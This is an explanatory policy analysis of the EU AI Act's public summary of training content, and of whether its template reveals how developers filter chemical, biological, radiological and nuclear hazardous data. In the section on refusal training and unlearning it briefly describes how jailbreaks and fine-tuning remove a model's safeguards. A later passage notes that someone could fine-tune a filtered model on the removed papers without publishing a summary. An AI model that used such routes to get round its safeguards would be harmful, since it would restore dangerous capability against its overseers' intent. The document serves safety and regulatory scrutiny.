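# The EU public summary of AI training content and what it shows about the filtering of hazardous data

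## The EU training summary and hazardous-data filtering

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. General-purpose AI models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Some of their developers say that they remove hazardous data before training. Hazardous data is material that could help someone cause mass harm, especially with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most of these models, so the public summary could help them check whether developers have removed such material. How useful it is for this purpose depends on what EU lawmakers intended the summary to do and on how filtering changes a dataset.

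### The duty to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires providers, the companies or bodies that place models on the EU market, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The article does not define "sufficiently detailed". The main guide to its meaning is recital 107, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Under that recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main data collections and describing the other sources in a narrative. A filter's word list and cut-off score fit that description badly because they are technical details.

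The Act applies to providers wherever they have their headquarters, whether they sell their models or give them away. It does not cover models built and used solely for scientific research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that lawmakers left Article 53(1)(d) unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

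Under the European Commission's current official text of *Article 53*, providers of open-source models must still publish the summary. They need not draw up technical documentation for the authorities or an information pack for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risks.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and instructions for filling it in. A provider should publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, in a visible place on its official website and wherever it distributes the model. If it keeps training the model on new data, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary's content. The summary has to cover every stage of training, but not data the model only retrieves while in use. A company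 that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become a provider itself reports only the data it used for the modification, so readers also need the original model's summary to see what the rest of the training used.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Until then, the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

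Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their training summaries. Until then, a missing summary for a model from early 2025 does not indicate a breach. The summary may also be incomplete when it appears, because the Commission lets providers of these older models omit information that they cannot find despite their best efforts, or could retrieve only with a disproportionate burden, as long as they state and justify the gap.

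### Where the template came from and whom it serves

Copyright was the most prominent concern from the start. Recital 107 explicitly mentions copyright holders, and in France the culture minister set up a task force to clarify the article and propose a template on France's behalf. CSPLA (2024), the French advisory council on literary and artistic property, published the task force's report.

The AI Office held a consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received over 430 responses. It then drafted a preliminary approach and invited written comments from the people helping to draft the Code of Practice, the EU's code for general-purpose AI models. The final template takes account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including providers, business associations, rightsholders' organisations, academics, civil society groups and public authorities. The Commission published it on 24 July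 2025, nine days before the duty began. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Commission states in its FAQ that providers must use the template. The template has three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and a short part on data processing that includes the removal of illegal content.

In the Explanatory Notice the European Commission lists the interests that the summary should serve:

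- Copyright and other intellectual property: rightsholders need to know what went into a model before they can enforce their rights.
- Data protection: people can learn whether a provider trained on scraped personal data or on their interactions with its products. The Commission mentions consumer rights here as well.
- Non-discrimination, and linguistic and cultural diversity: companies that build on a model can judge how varied its training data was and compensate where necessary.
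- Research: academics can evaluate a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used".
- Competition: users and companies can see whether a provider trained its model on the outputs of other models or on its own customers' data.

The phrase about risks and harms is the closest the list comes to mentioning hazardous data. It gives a safety researcher a legitimate reason to read a summary and to complain if it is uninformative. But the Commission put the phrase under the freedom of science, and the list does not include public security.

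The Commission also had to protect trade secrets. It says that it designed the template to keep commercially sensitive information confidential, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Filtering is a form of curation, so a provider that declines to describe its filter in detail can cite that sentence.

### How a filter works

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Towards the end of pre-training, some developers add a stage known as annealing or midtraining, in which they use a higher proportion of high-quality and specialist text. In post-training, developers use much smaller sets of examples and feedback to teach the model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain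 requests.

Most descriptions of filters are vague, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is an exception. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who work mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a filter for text related to biological threats, trained models with and without it, and published the details.

A developer must first define what counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 scientific papers on subjects such as dual-use virology and the genetic engineering of viruses, which other researchers had collected as a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous biology. Hazardous text is hard to define because much of the relevant material is dual-use, lawful and useful in ordinary science. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, calls it an open question how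 precisely a developer can target harmful information without affecting the rest.

The first screen is a blocklist, which takes little compute to apply. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 of their papers and check that each was relevant to biological risk, which left 6,178 terms. Some are innocent on their own, such as "firefly luciferase", a common laboratory marker, and "aedes albopictus", a mosquito. Documents with two or more listed terms went on to the next check. About 92% of the pre-training documents had fewer than two and stayed in the dataset.

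In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch (its recall). Only 58% of the documents it caught were actual targets (its precision), and this fell to 44% when the researchers added ordinary web pages to the test. A blocklist used alone therefore removes many harmless biology documents along with nearly all of its targets.

A developer can keep some of the caught documents by passing them all to a classifier, a model that scores each one for hazard, and removing only those that score above a set threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples. The most computationally demanding version of their whole pipeline, including scanning and scoring, added only 0.83% to the computation that training required.

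The share of documents removed depends heavily on the filter settings. In the annealing stage, the researchers removed 9.36% of documents with the blocklist alone. When they added the classifier, they removed 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5. In the pre-training data, the strictest setting removed 8.42% and the loosest 0.94%. A developer could truthfully describe any of the resulting models as filtered. Readers also cannot compare thresholds between developers, such as the 0.939 chosen by Chen and colleagues, because each classifier has its own scale.

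Most developers who have described their filters remove whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, either by preventing the model from learning from them or by replacing them with a blank marker. They found that this reduced the unwanted knowledge as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

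A filtered dataset can also be as large as an unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered set from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered set, and O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text to keep the number of training tokens the same.

### Why developers remove knowledge instead of training refusal

Developers can instead leave the data unfiltered and train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training changes how the model responds, but the hazardous knowledge stays in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Users can extract that knowledge with jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass the refusal training. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which is a short extra round of training.

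Researchers have tried to erase hazardous knowledge from models after pre-training, which is called unlearning, with limited success. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing unlearning techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. Rathi and Radford say more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it after pre-training.

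This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor what users type and block dangerous answers, but it can't do either on downloaded copies of a model it has released, and it can't recall those copies.

Filtering avoids this problem because the model never learns the material. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, over ten times as many as models with post-training safeguards. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms for an attacker who already has the equipment and the data.

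Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also found that filtering outlasts unlearning, but they improved on filtering considerably by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pre-training as well as filtering it out. A small model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered one. A filter therefore delays relearning, and the length of the delay depends on how the developer trains the model. All of these experiments used language models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Work on other kinds of model is only beginning, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) is among the first studies to look at biological models.

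A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model that never learned a fact can still use it when a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool retrieves it. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed this by giving filtered models a passage containing the answer. None of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as laboratory science, but much less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Even a developer that describes its filter truthfully can therefore need other safeguards.

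### Six facts that make a filtering claim checkable

According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier developers use some basic data filtering for safety. Developers disclose little about this filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged success. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their openness and found that training data in general was among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also rewritten many of the indicators.

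The EU summaries also lack official criteria for outsiders to judge whether they are transparent and useful enough. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that the Commission has given none in the Explanatory Notice or in its guidelines.

For filtering, the details that O'Brien and colleagues found missing make a good starting point. The way a filter works adds two more, the training stages and the error rates. A reader who wants to check a claim needs to know:

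1. The target. "We removed CBRN content" could mean a few sets of weapon instructions or a large part of published virology. The developer has to say which subjects it covered and how it treated dual-use material.
2. The method. This means a blocklist, a classifier or both in sequence, and whether the developer removed whole documents or only parts of them.
3. The training stages covered. A developer that filters only its web data may leave hazardous papers in the specialist text it adds during annealing, or in its post-training data.
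4. The threshold and error rates. The threshold is uninformative without an estimate of how many hazardous documents the filter misses and how many harmless ones it removes.
5. The amount removed, as a share of documents or tokens at each stage. A share of the original data is more useful than the final size of the dataset, since the developer may have topped it up.
6. The measured effect on the model. This calls for test results with and without the filter, on hazardous and ordinary subjects, together with the score that pure guessing would earn. Chen and colleagues reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability. In raw terms, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing yields 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance. Good error rates are no substitute for such a test. The classifier that did best on their sample documents made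 the trained model slightly better at the harmful questions when they added it to the filter as a second check.

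## What each field of the template asks about filtering

A provider can complete every required field of the template without giving any of the six facts about its filter, unless the material it removed was illegal. A few fields come close to requiring these facts, and several have optional boxes where a provider could describe the filter in full. The European Commission's download page has only the July 2025 version of the template.

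### How the Commission weighed trade secrets

The European AI Office (2025) presented a draft of the template in January 2025. One of the draft's principles was to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe", and filtering is part of the recipe. In the 2024 consultation, AI companies opposed disclosing specific data treatment processes or the precise composition of their data, and argued that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities. Rightsholders and non-governmental organisations wanted far more disclosure, including a list of every work in the training data.

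The European Commission's final Explanatory Notice requires specific details only where people need them to meaningfully exercise their rights under Union law. A novelist whose books a provider scraped clearly needs such details. Details about hazardous data rarely meet this condition, because few people have a legal right that depends on whether a provider removed a set of virology papers. Researchers can appeal to the freedom of science, but the Commission did not create a field on hazard filtering for them.

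The level of detail also depends on where the data came from. Providers disclose most about public datasets, which anyone can already inspect, and least about data they licensed from rightsholders. They never have to give the exact mix of sources.

### Size and general characteristics (Section 1)

At the top of the form, a provider enters the summary's version number, links to any earlier versions and the date of the last update. The provider gives its contact details in Section 1.1. In Section 1.2, it names the model versions that the summary covers and links to any other public documentation, such as the model card. That link may be the most useful item in Section 1 for a reader interested in filtering, because a developer can describe its filter in the model card at any length. The Commission does not require the linked document to mention filtering.

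Section 1.3 covers the size of the training data. For text, the provider ticks one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider can instead give an approximate text size in another unit. The boundaries between bands are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video.

The provider estimates the size of the training data after pre-processing, which includes filtering, and before training. The template has no field for the size before filtering, so a reader cannot work out how much the provider removed. The estimate also combines all sources and can leave out dynamic datasets, meaning those that keep changing. In its January draft, the European AI Office had asked for actual numbers of tokens or bytes, both overall and for each kind of source. Those numbers would not have shown how much a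 filter removed either, because the draft had no before-and-after comparison.

Along with the size, the provider describes the types of content in general terms. The Commission's examples for text include fiction, scientific text, legal documents and source code. A provider that trained on biology papers could write "scientific text" whether or not it had removed the dangerous ones. The provider then gives the date of its most recent data and the languages covered. Under "other relevant characteristics", it adds details such as regional or demographic features, but only where the information is readily available, relevant and feasible to provide.

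Section 1.3 ends with an optional comments box. The Commission suggests that providers use it to explain how they compressed or tokenised the data when calculating its size. Providers could also use it to state how many tokens their filters removed.

### The list of sources (Section 2)

The introduction to Section 2 defines a dataset as "a single, pre-packaged collection of data" and adds that filtering such a collection does not create a new dataset to report. A provider that removed every page about enhancing viruses from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, would still report "Common Crawl", just as a provider that removed nothing would.

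#### Public and private datasets

In Section 2.1 a provider names and links each large public dataset. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same kind (text, images, audio or video) that the provider trained on. The threshold in the January draft was 5%. The provider measures the dataset after filtering, and must not split it to stay below the threshold. Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), which the think tank wrote with the Mozilla Foundation, had warned that a provider could divide Common Crawl by language or web domain until no piece was large enough to report.

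A provider that used only part of a large dataset must also "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". Apart from the field on illegal content, this is the closest the required fields come to covering hazard filters. A provider that removed 5% of a dataset arguably used only part of it and should explain how it chose the rest. But the instruction may be meant for simpler cases, such as a provider that took only the German pages, and the Commission gives no example to settle this. Even if the instruction does cover hazard filters, an answer such as "we selected documents by language, quality and safety" would probably be enough. Readers would learn that some safety filter exists, but not what the provider filtered for.

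The template requires only a general description of public datasets below the 3% threshold. A specialist collection of biology papers could easily fall below that threshold if the training data also includes a web archive, even though a hazard filter matters more for such a collection than for most of the web.

Section 2.2 covers private datasets. The provider says only whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders and what kinds of data they cover. If it licensed a publisher's entire archive of microbiology journals, it would tick "yes" and "text". For other private datasets, the provider gives the name if their use is publicly known and otherwise describes their content in general terms. Neither part of Section 2.2 requires the provider to say what it removed.

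#### Crawled web pages

Section 2.3 covers pages that the provider collected itself or had others collect. Providers name their crawlers (the programs that collect the pages) and explain each one's purpose and behaviour, such as whether it respects paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which website owners list what crawlers should not access. They also give the collection period and comprehensively describe the content and the types of website.

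The form's most concrete requirement is a list of the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The list includes only domains whose content the provider used for training, so a site that the provider blocked completely should not appear. But the list gives only domain names, such as "example.com", so a repository with a million harmless papers and a thousand dangerous ones takes up one line whether or not the provider filtered out the dangerous ones. Providers can choose to add more domains or the addresses of individual works.

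#### User data, synthetic data and other sources

In Section 2.4 a provider states whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and describes the products. It does not have to explain how it screened that data.

Section 2.5 covers synthetic data, meaning the outputs of one AI model used directly to train another. The European Commission excludes "the use of AI models to clean or enrich data" from this section. A hazard classifier cleans data, so the provider does not have to name it here. The same exclusion would cover the language model that O'Brien and colleagues used to compile their blocklist. However, if a provider replaced the text it removed with harmless text written by an AI model, it would have to report the new text as synthetic data, though it would not have to explain why it needed the replacement.

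Section 2.6 covers all other sources, such as books the provider scanned and examples it paid people to write or label. Human-written examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests belong here. The provider describes these sources in a short narrative, and the section has no question about filtering.

### Copyright opt-outs and illegal content (Section 3)

Section 3.1 covers data that providers remove or avoid for legal reasons. EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless rightsholders opt out. Providers describe how they respect those opt-outs and state whether they have signed the Code of Practice. A virology journal might be missing from the training data because its publisher opted out, so its absence would not be evidence of hazard filtering.

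Section 3.2, "Removal of illegal content", is the only required field about removing material because of its content. The provider gives a "general description of measures taken" to avoid or remove content that is illegal under Union law. The European Commission lists "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers" as examples, which developers also use to filter hazardous data. It specifically mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. It calls such measures "advisable" where the data is likely to include illegal material, but does not tell providers to filter.

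Section 3.2 does not require a provider to reveal specific details of its internal business practices or trade secrets. The provider can therefore leave out its word lists, thresholds and probably its error rates, even for illegal content.

The Commission also excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". It is unclear whether this exclusion covers hazard filters. A provider could argue that choosing which biology papers to keep is data selection. A critic could reply that the Commission meant choices that improve a model, whereas a hazard filter is meant to make it worse at something. The question hardly matters for lawful text, because Section 3.2 covers only measures against illegal content. It would matter for a filter that removes both legal and illegal material, since the provider could describe the part aimed at illegal content and leave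 out the rest.

The January draft was broader. Under the heading "Removal of unwanted content", the European AI Office asked providers to describe what content they considered unwanted and list the measures they took against it. A developer that filtered out dual-use virology would have had to describe that filtering under this heading. Providers could also mention filtering by the people who compiled their public datasets, an option missing from the final Section 3.2.

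Open Future objected that the draft gave providers too much discretion by letting each decide what content was unwanted. It wanted more information about filtering, partly because this could show whether providers were trying to prevent harmful outputs. The final version removes that discretion by limiting the field to illegal content, but most hazard filters also exclude lawful text.

Civil-society groups had proposed a fuller template before the draft appeared. *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) asked providers to describe how they remove data, including "potentially harmful content", in enough detail for readers to understand the methods and the reasons for using them. It also asked providers to explain how processing might have changed the characteristics of the data. These requests would have covered what a hazard filter targets and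 how it works, but the proposal did not explicitly ask for error rates or tests of the trained model.

In the final template, the best place for information about filtering hazardous data is Section 3.3, an optional box for other information about data processing. The European Commission encourages providers to use it for measures "relevant for the respect and exercise of rights protected under Union law". This wording does not obviously cover a filter against weapons-related text, but the Commission also lets providers disclose more than the minimum, so they have little reason to worry that describing such a filter would be out of place. The Commission describes the template in its FAQ as the "sole guidance" for these summaries, so providers will find no further instructions elsewhere.

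Outside graders may not reward a provider for describing its hazard filter either. Blankvoort and colleagues score summaries with 242 weighted questions. The four questions on Section 3.2 have a weight of 15 each, and one of them checks that the provider has not included information about data selection, so describing the filter there risks losing marks. Describing it in Section 3.3 would gain almost no marks, because the three questions on that section have a weight of 1 each, compared with 25 for each question about the list of crawled domains.

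### When a filter changes between versions

Developers often release several versions of a model, and they may change their filters between them. A provider can publish one summary for several models or versions if the content of their summaries is identical. Only the answers on the form have to match, and two different training datasets can produce the same answers.

Suppose a provider trains two versions of a model from the same sources, but for one version it filters out text about biological threats and replaces it with other text from those sources. Both versions could have the same size band, named datasets, listed domains and measures against illegal content. Unless the provider mentions the hazard filter in Section 2.1 or an optional box, it can publish the same summary for both, and a reader can't tell which version was trained on filtered data.

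If a company builds a new version of a model it already has on the market and the summaries differ, the new summary needs to cover only the new data and link to the original. The same rule applies when another company modifies the model. An answer in Section 3.2 of the newer summary may therefore apply only to a small fine-tuning dataset.

Regular updates may not reveal a changed filter either, because only additional training data triggers them. A new filter can't remove anything from a trained model, so it affects only later data or models. If a provider loosens its filter and then trains on a new batch of scientific papers, it may have to update the summary because of the papers, but it does not have to report that it loosened the filter.

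The version number and links at the top of the form help readers compare successive summaries. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for example, is v1.5, dated 17 July 2026. The form has no field for listing what changed, although Blankvoort and colleagues include a clear indication of changes among their criteria.

Some changes to a model produce no summary. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's digest of the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Fine-tuning usually takes far less. A company could therefore download a filtered model, fine-tune it on the papers that the original developer removed, and release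 the result without having to publish a summary. Under the guidelines, a model fine-tuned by its original developer counts as the same model, however much computation the developer uses.

Specialised scientific models may also fall outside the duty. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the main test is whether a model took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that generates only protein sequences would normally not meet the second condition, even if its developer had filtered dangerous viruses out of the training data. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

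### The fields compared with the checklist

The table shows where a provider must or may give each of the six facts about a hazard filter.

| Fact about the filter | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Not asked, except for illegal content (3.2) | 3.3 |
| Method | General description for illegal content (3.2); general approach where the provider used part of a large public dataset (2.1) | 3.3 |
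| Training stages covered | Not asked; the summary covers all stages together | 3.3 |
| Threshold and error rates | Not asked | 3.3 |
| Amount removed | Not asked; the size band describes what remained (1.3) | Comments in 1.3 and Section 2; 3.3 |
| Measured effect on the model | Not asked; a linked model card may report it (1.2) | 3.3 |

A provider does not have to say which dataset belongs to which training stage. Even if it names all its datasets and describes a filter, a reader may not know which stages the filter covered.

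### Two sample answers

A provider could answer Section 3.2 like this:

> We take measures to avoid and remove content that is illegal under Union law. Our crawlers skip websites on blocklists of known sources of child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. After collection, we use keyword filters and classifiers to find illegal text, and we compare images with databases of known illegal material. Before training, we remove what we find. Section 3.1 describes how we respect copyright opt-outs.

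If true, this answer gives the Commission the general description it asks for. It would also do well on the questions that Blankvoort and colleagues use for Section 3.2. Yet a company with a strict filter against biological threats and a company with none could both publish it word for word. The answer does not mention CBRN material, but a hurried reader might take its mention of classifiers as support for a developer's claim that it filters such material.

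The next example is a voluntary entry for Section 3.3 that covers the whole checklist. The provider and the figures are invented.

> We give this information to help researchers assess the risks associated with our training data. We remove text that offers practical help with producing or enhancing biological agents capable of mass harm, including lawfully published laboratory methods. We keep textbooks, clinical guidance and research on the spread of disease. We do not filter for chemical, radiological or nuclear hazards. We first select documents that contain at least two of the 5,000 technical terms on our blocklist. A classifier then scores each selected document, and we remove the whole document if it scores above 0.2. We filter all pre-training data, including the specialist text we add near the end, but not our post-training data. On a test set that biologists labelled by hand, the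 complete filter missed 6% of the hazardous documents and removed 1% of the harmless ones. We removed 1.4% of documents from the main pre-training data and 3.8% from the specialist text, and replaced them with other text from the same sources. To measure the effect, we trained two smaller models that differed only in whether we had filtered their data. On multiple-choice questions about biological threats, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 46% and the filtered model 31%. On general biology, the unfiltered model scored 62% and the filtered model 61%.

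The entry is three paragraphs long and contains no blocklist terms, dataset names or details of how the classifier works. A competitor would learn little from it about how to build a better model, and an attacker would not get a list of the papers that the provider considered most dangerous. The entry also shows three limits that a bare claim of "CBRN filtering" would leave out. The provider filtered only for biological hazards, did not filter its post-training data, and measured the effect on smaller models than the one it sells.

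## Whether weapons-related material counts as illegal content

Most text that a hazard filter removes is lawful, so providers do not have to mention its removal in Section 3.2 of the template. The main exception is weapons instructions circulated for terrorist purposes. The European Commission does not define "illegal content under Union law" in the template or the Explanatory Notice. Its three examples, "child sexual abuse material", "terrorist content" and "non-authorised use of material protected by intellectual property rights", follow the words "in particular", so other material can count too. Whether weapons-related material is illegal therefore depends on other EU laws.

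### The general definition of illegal content

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online platforms and other internet intermediaries, contains EU law's broadest definition of illegal content. Article 3(h), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces on its website, defines it as any information that "in itself or in relation to an activity" breaks EU law or any member state's law that complies with EU law.

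Recital 12 of the Digital Services Act lists examples of illegal content, including the sharing of child abuse images, terrorist content, unauthorised use of copyright material, online stalking and the sale of counterfeit goods. All three of the template's examples are on the list, so the Commission may have had the Act's definition in mind. But EU lawmakers wrote that definition only for that Act, which does not regulate the training of AI models.

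Under Recital 12, information about an illegal activity is illegal content only if some rule makes the information itself illegal. This suggests that the words "in relation to an activity" do not cover every text that could help someone commit a crime. The recital gives the example of an eyewitness video of a possible crime, which is not illegal content if people may legally record and share it. By the same logic, a paper on how a toxin works is not illegal content merely because a poisoner could use it.

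A 2024 contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, called the definition broad and rather vague and argued that it does not settle which country's law a company should apply. The template partly avoids this problem because it refers only to Union law. If one member state banned all bomb-making instructions and the others did not, a provider could argue that the ban was outside Section 3.2.

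National law still matters because the EU mostly legislates on crime through directives, which member states then write into their own criminal codes. This is why child sexual abuse images, the template's first example, are criminal across the EU. The most sensible reading of "illegal content under Union law" is therefore content that the EU either prohibits directly or requires member states to prohibit.

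### When weapons instructions become terrorist content

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) defines terrorist content and requires hosting services, such as social networks, to remove it within one hour of an order from a national authority. The definition covers material that incites terrorist offences, asks people to commit them, recruits for a terrorist group or threatens an attack. It also covers instructions for making or using "explosives, firearms or other weapons or noxious or hazardous substances". Recital 11 adds chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear substances, so the definition extends to the weapons that hazard filters are meant to guard against.

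But instructions count as terrorist content only if they are "for the purpose of committing or contributing to the commission of" a terrorist offence. Article 2(7)(d) lists instructions on weapons, on hazardous substances and on "other specific methods or techniques", and this condition probably applies to every item. Recital 11 requires the definition to be consistent with the EU's criminal law on terrorism, where the matching offence clearly requires a terrorist purpose for every item. The English text of the article leaves some doubt because, unlike the criminal offence, it has no comma before the condition. If the condition applied only to the last item, all weapons instructions would be terrorist content, including the manual for a hunting rifle.

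Article 1(3) exempts material disseminated to the public for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. An assessment must determine the "true purpose" of the dissemination, so labelling a bomb-making guide "for research only" isn't enough alone to exempt it. Under recital 11, authorities and hosting services should consider the material's wording, context and potential to cause harm. Another important factor is whether it comes from a person or group on the EU's terrorist list.

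The same instructions can therefore be legal in one context and illegal in another. A laboratory method is lawful in a scientific journal, but it could become terrorist content if an extremist channel reposts it with advice on choosing targets. An army's old explosives manual would probably be lawful on a military history website, no matter how dangerous its contents are.

This makes the legal category hard to use as a filter. A classifier usually scores the words of a document and has little information about why someone posted it. A developer that sets its classifier to catch every terrorist manual will also remove lawful text that resembles one. Blocking websites known to belong to terrorist groups would follow the legal definition more closely but leave in the same technical information from other sites.

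### Whether a developer may hold such material

Regulation 2021/784 governs what hosting services show to the public. It does not prohibit an AI developer from keeping a terrorist manual in a dataset or training a model on it. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the Regulation takes its definitions of terrorist offences and terrorist groups from an earlier law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2017/541* (2017). The Directive comes closer to regulating possession because it requires member states to criminalise both giving and receiving training for terrorism.

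Giving weapons instructions is the offence of providing training for terrorism only if the provider acts for a terrorist purpose and knows that others intend to use the skills for it. The offence of receiving training can include self-study, such as downloading an explosives manual, but only if the person intends to commit or contribute to a terrorist offence. Under recital 11 of the Directive, collecting material for "legitimate purposes, such as academic or research purposes" is not receiving training. The recital does not mention commercial AI training, but a company that scrapes the web to build a language model would not normally have the required intent.

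The Directive also lists research into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a terrorist offence, but only when it is done with a terrorist aim, such as seriously intimidating a population or unduly compelling a government to act. Recital 40 states that the Directive should not restrict the dissemination of information for scientific or academic purposes.

So a developer can probably hold a terrorist manual without breaking either law, although the Directive sets only minimum rules and some member states may be stricter. The template still treats terrorist content as illegal. The European Commission explains in the Notice that it asks about illegal content because a model might reproduce and spread it "at scale". Whether Section 3.2 applies therefore depends on what the content is, and a provider should describe its measures against terrorist content even if it could lawfully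 have kept the material.

### Dual-use export rules

Export control is the area of EU law that deals most directly with dual-use material. Companies and researchers need a licence to export items on the EU's dual-use list. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains the latest version of the list, which covers goods, software and "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use the listed goods.

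The main rules apply when someone sends an item out of the EU, with further controls on transit, brokering and technical assistance. For the most sensitive items, they also apply to movement between member states. They do not prohibit people from holding or reading controlled information. The list also has two exemptions that cover most published science:

- Information in the public domain. The list defines this as technology or software available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction.
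- Basic scientific research. This is work that people do mainly to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily for a specific practical aim.

*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700*, a non-binding guide for research organisations, explains how these exemptions work. A paywalled journal article is still in the public domain if anyone may pay for access, but a document is not if its owner shows it only to people it has individually approved. On a nine-point scale of technological development, results from stages one and two generally count as basic research, results from stages three and four need case-by-case assessment, and results from later stages do not qualify.

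The public-domain exemption covers only information that is already public. A researcher who wants to publish controlled technology for the first time may need a licence, and could break the law by putting it online without one. But the European Commission says in its guide that the original violation "cannot be attributed" to someone else who later reuses the published information. The Commission makes this point about researchers, but the same reasoning would seem to protect an AI developer that trains on a published paper.

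Export rules can apply to unpublished information. For example, a developer might license confidential production data from a chemical company and send it to a data centre outside the EU. If the data includes controlled technology, the transfer may need an export licence, since electronic transmission counts as export. The data would still be lawful to hold inside the EU. Export rules therefore do not make any published science unlawful to hold or train on, and they give a provider no reason to report removing a virology paper as removing illegal content.

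### Five documents compared

The table applies these laws to five documents that a developer might find in its training data.

| Document | Illegal content under Union law? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An image of child sexual abuse | Yes | EU law requires member states to criminalise its possession and distribution |
| A terrorist group's weapons manual | Yes, in almost all cases | It gives weapons instructions for a terrorist purpose |
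| A peer-reviewed virology methods paper | No | The authors published it for research, and it is in the public domain |
| Published code that exploits a software flaw | Usually not | Its status depends on why someone distributes it |
| A pirated toxicology textbook | Yes | Someone copied it without permission |

The manual would be lawful in some settings, for example if a counter-terrorism archive published it for researchers. A provider that found it on the group's own website could not make that argument. The virology paper would remain lawful even if its methods were more useful to a skilled attacker than anything in the manual, because neither the Regulation nor the Directive has a test based on how dangerous information is.

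Exploit code is the least certain case. Security researchers publish it so that others can test and repair their systems. Distributing a hacking tool is a crime under Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems, if the distributor has no right to do so and intends someone to use it for an attack. The same file could therefore be lawful on a researcher's website and illegal on a criminal forum. It could also be terrorist content, because the Terrorism Directive counts some serious attacks on computer systems as terrorist offences when the attacker has a terrorist aim. Export rules exempt software already in the public domain.

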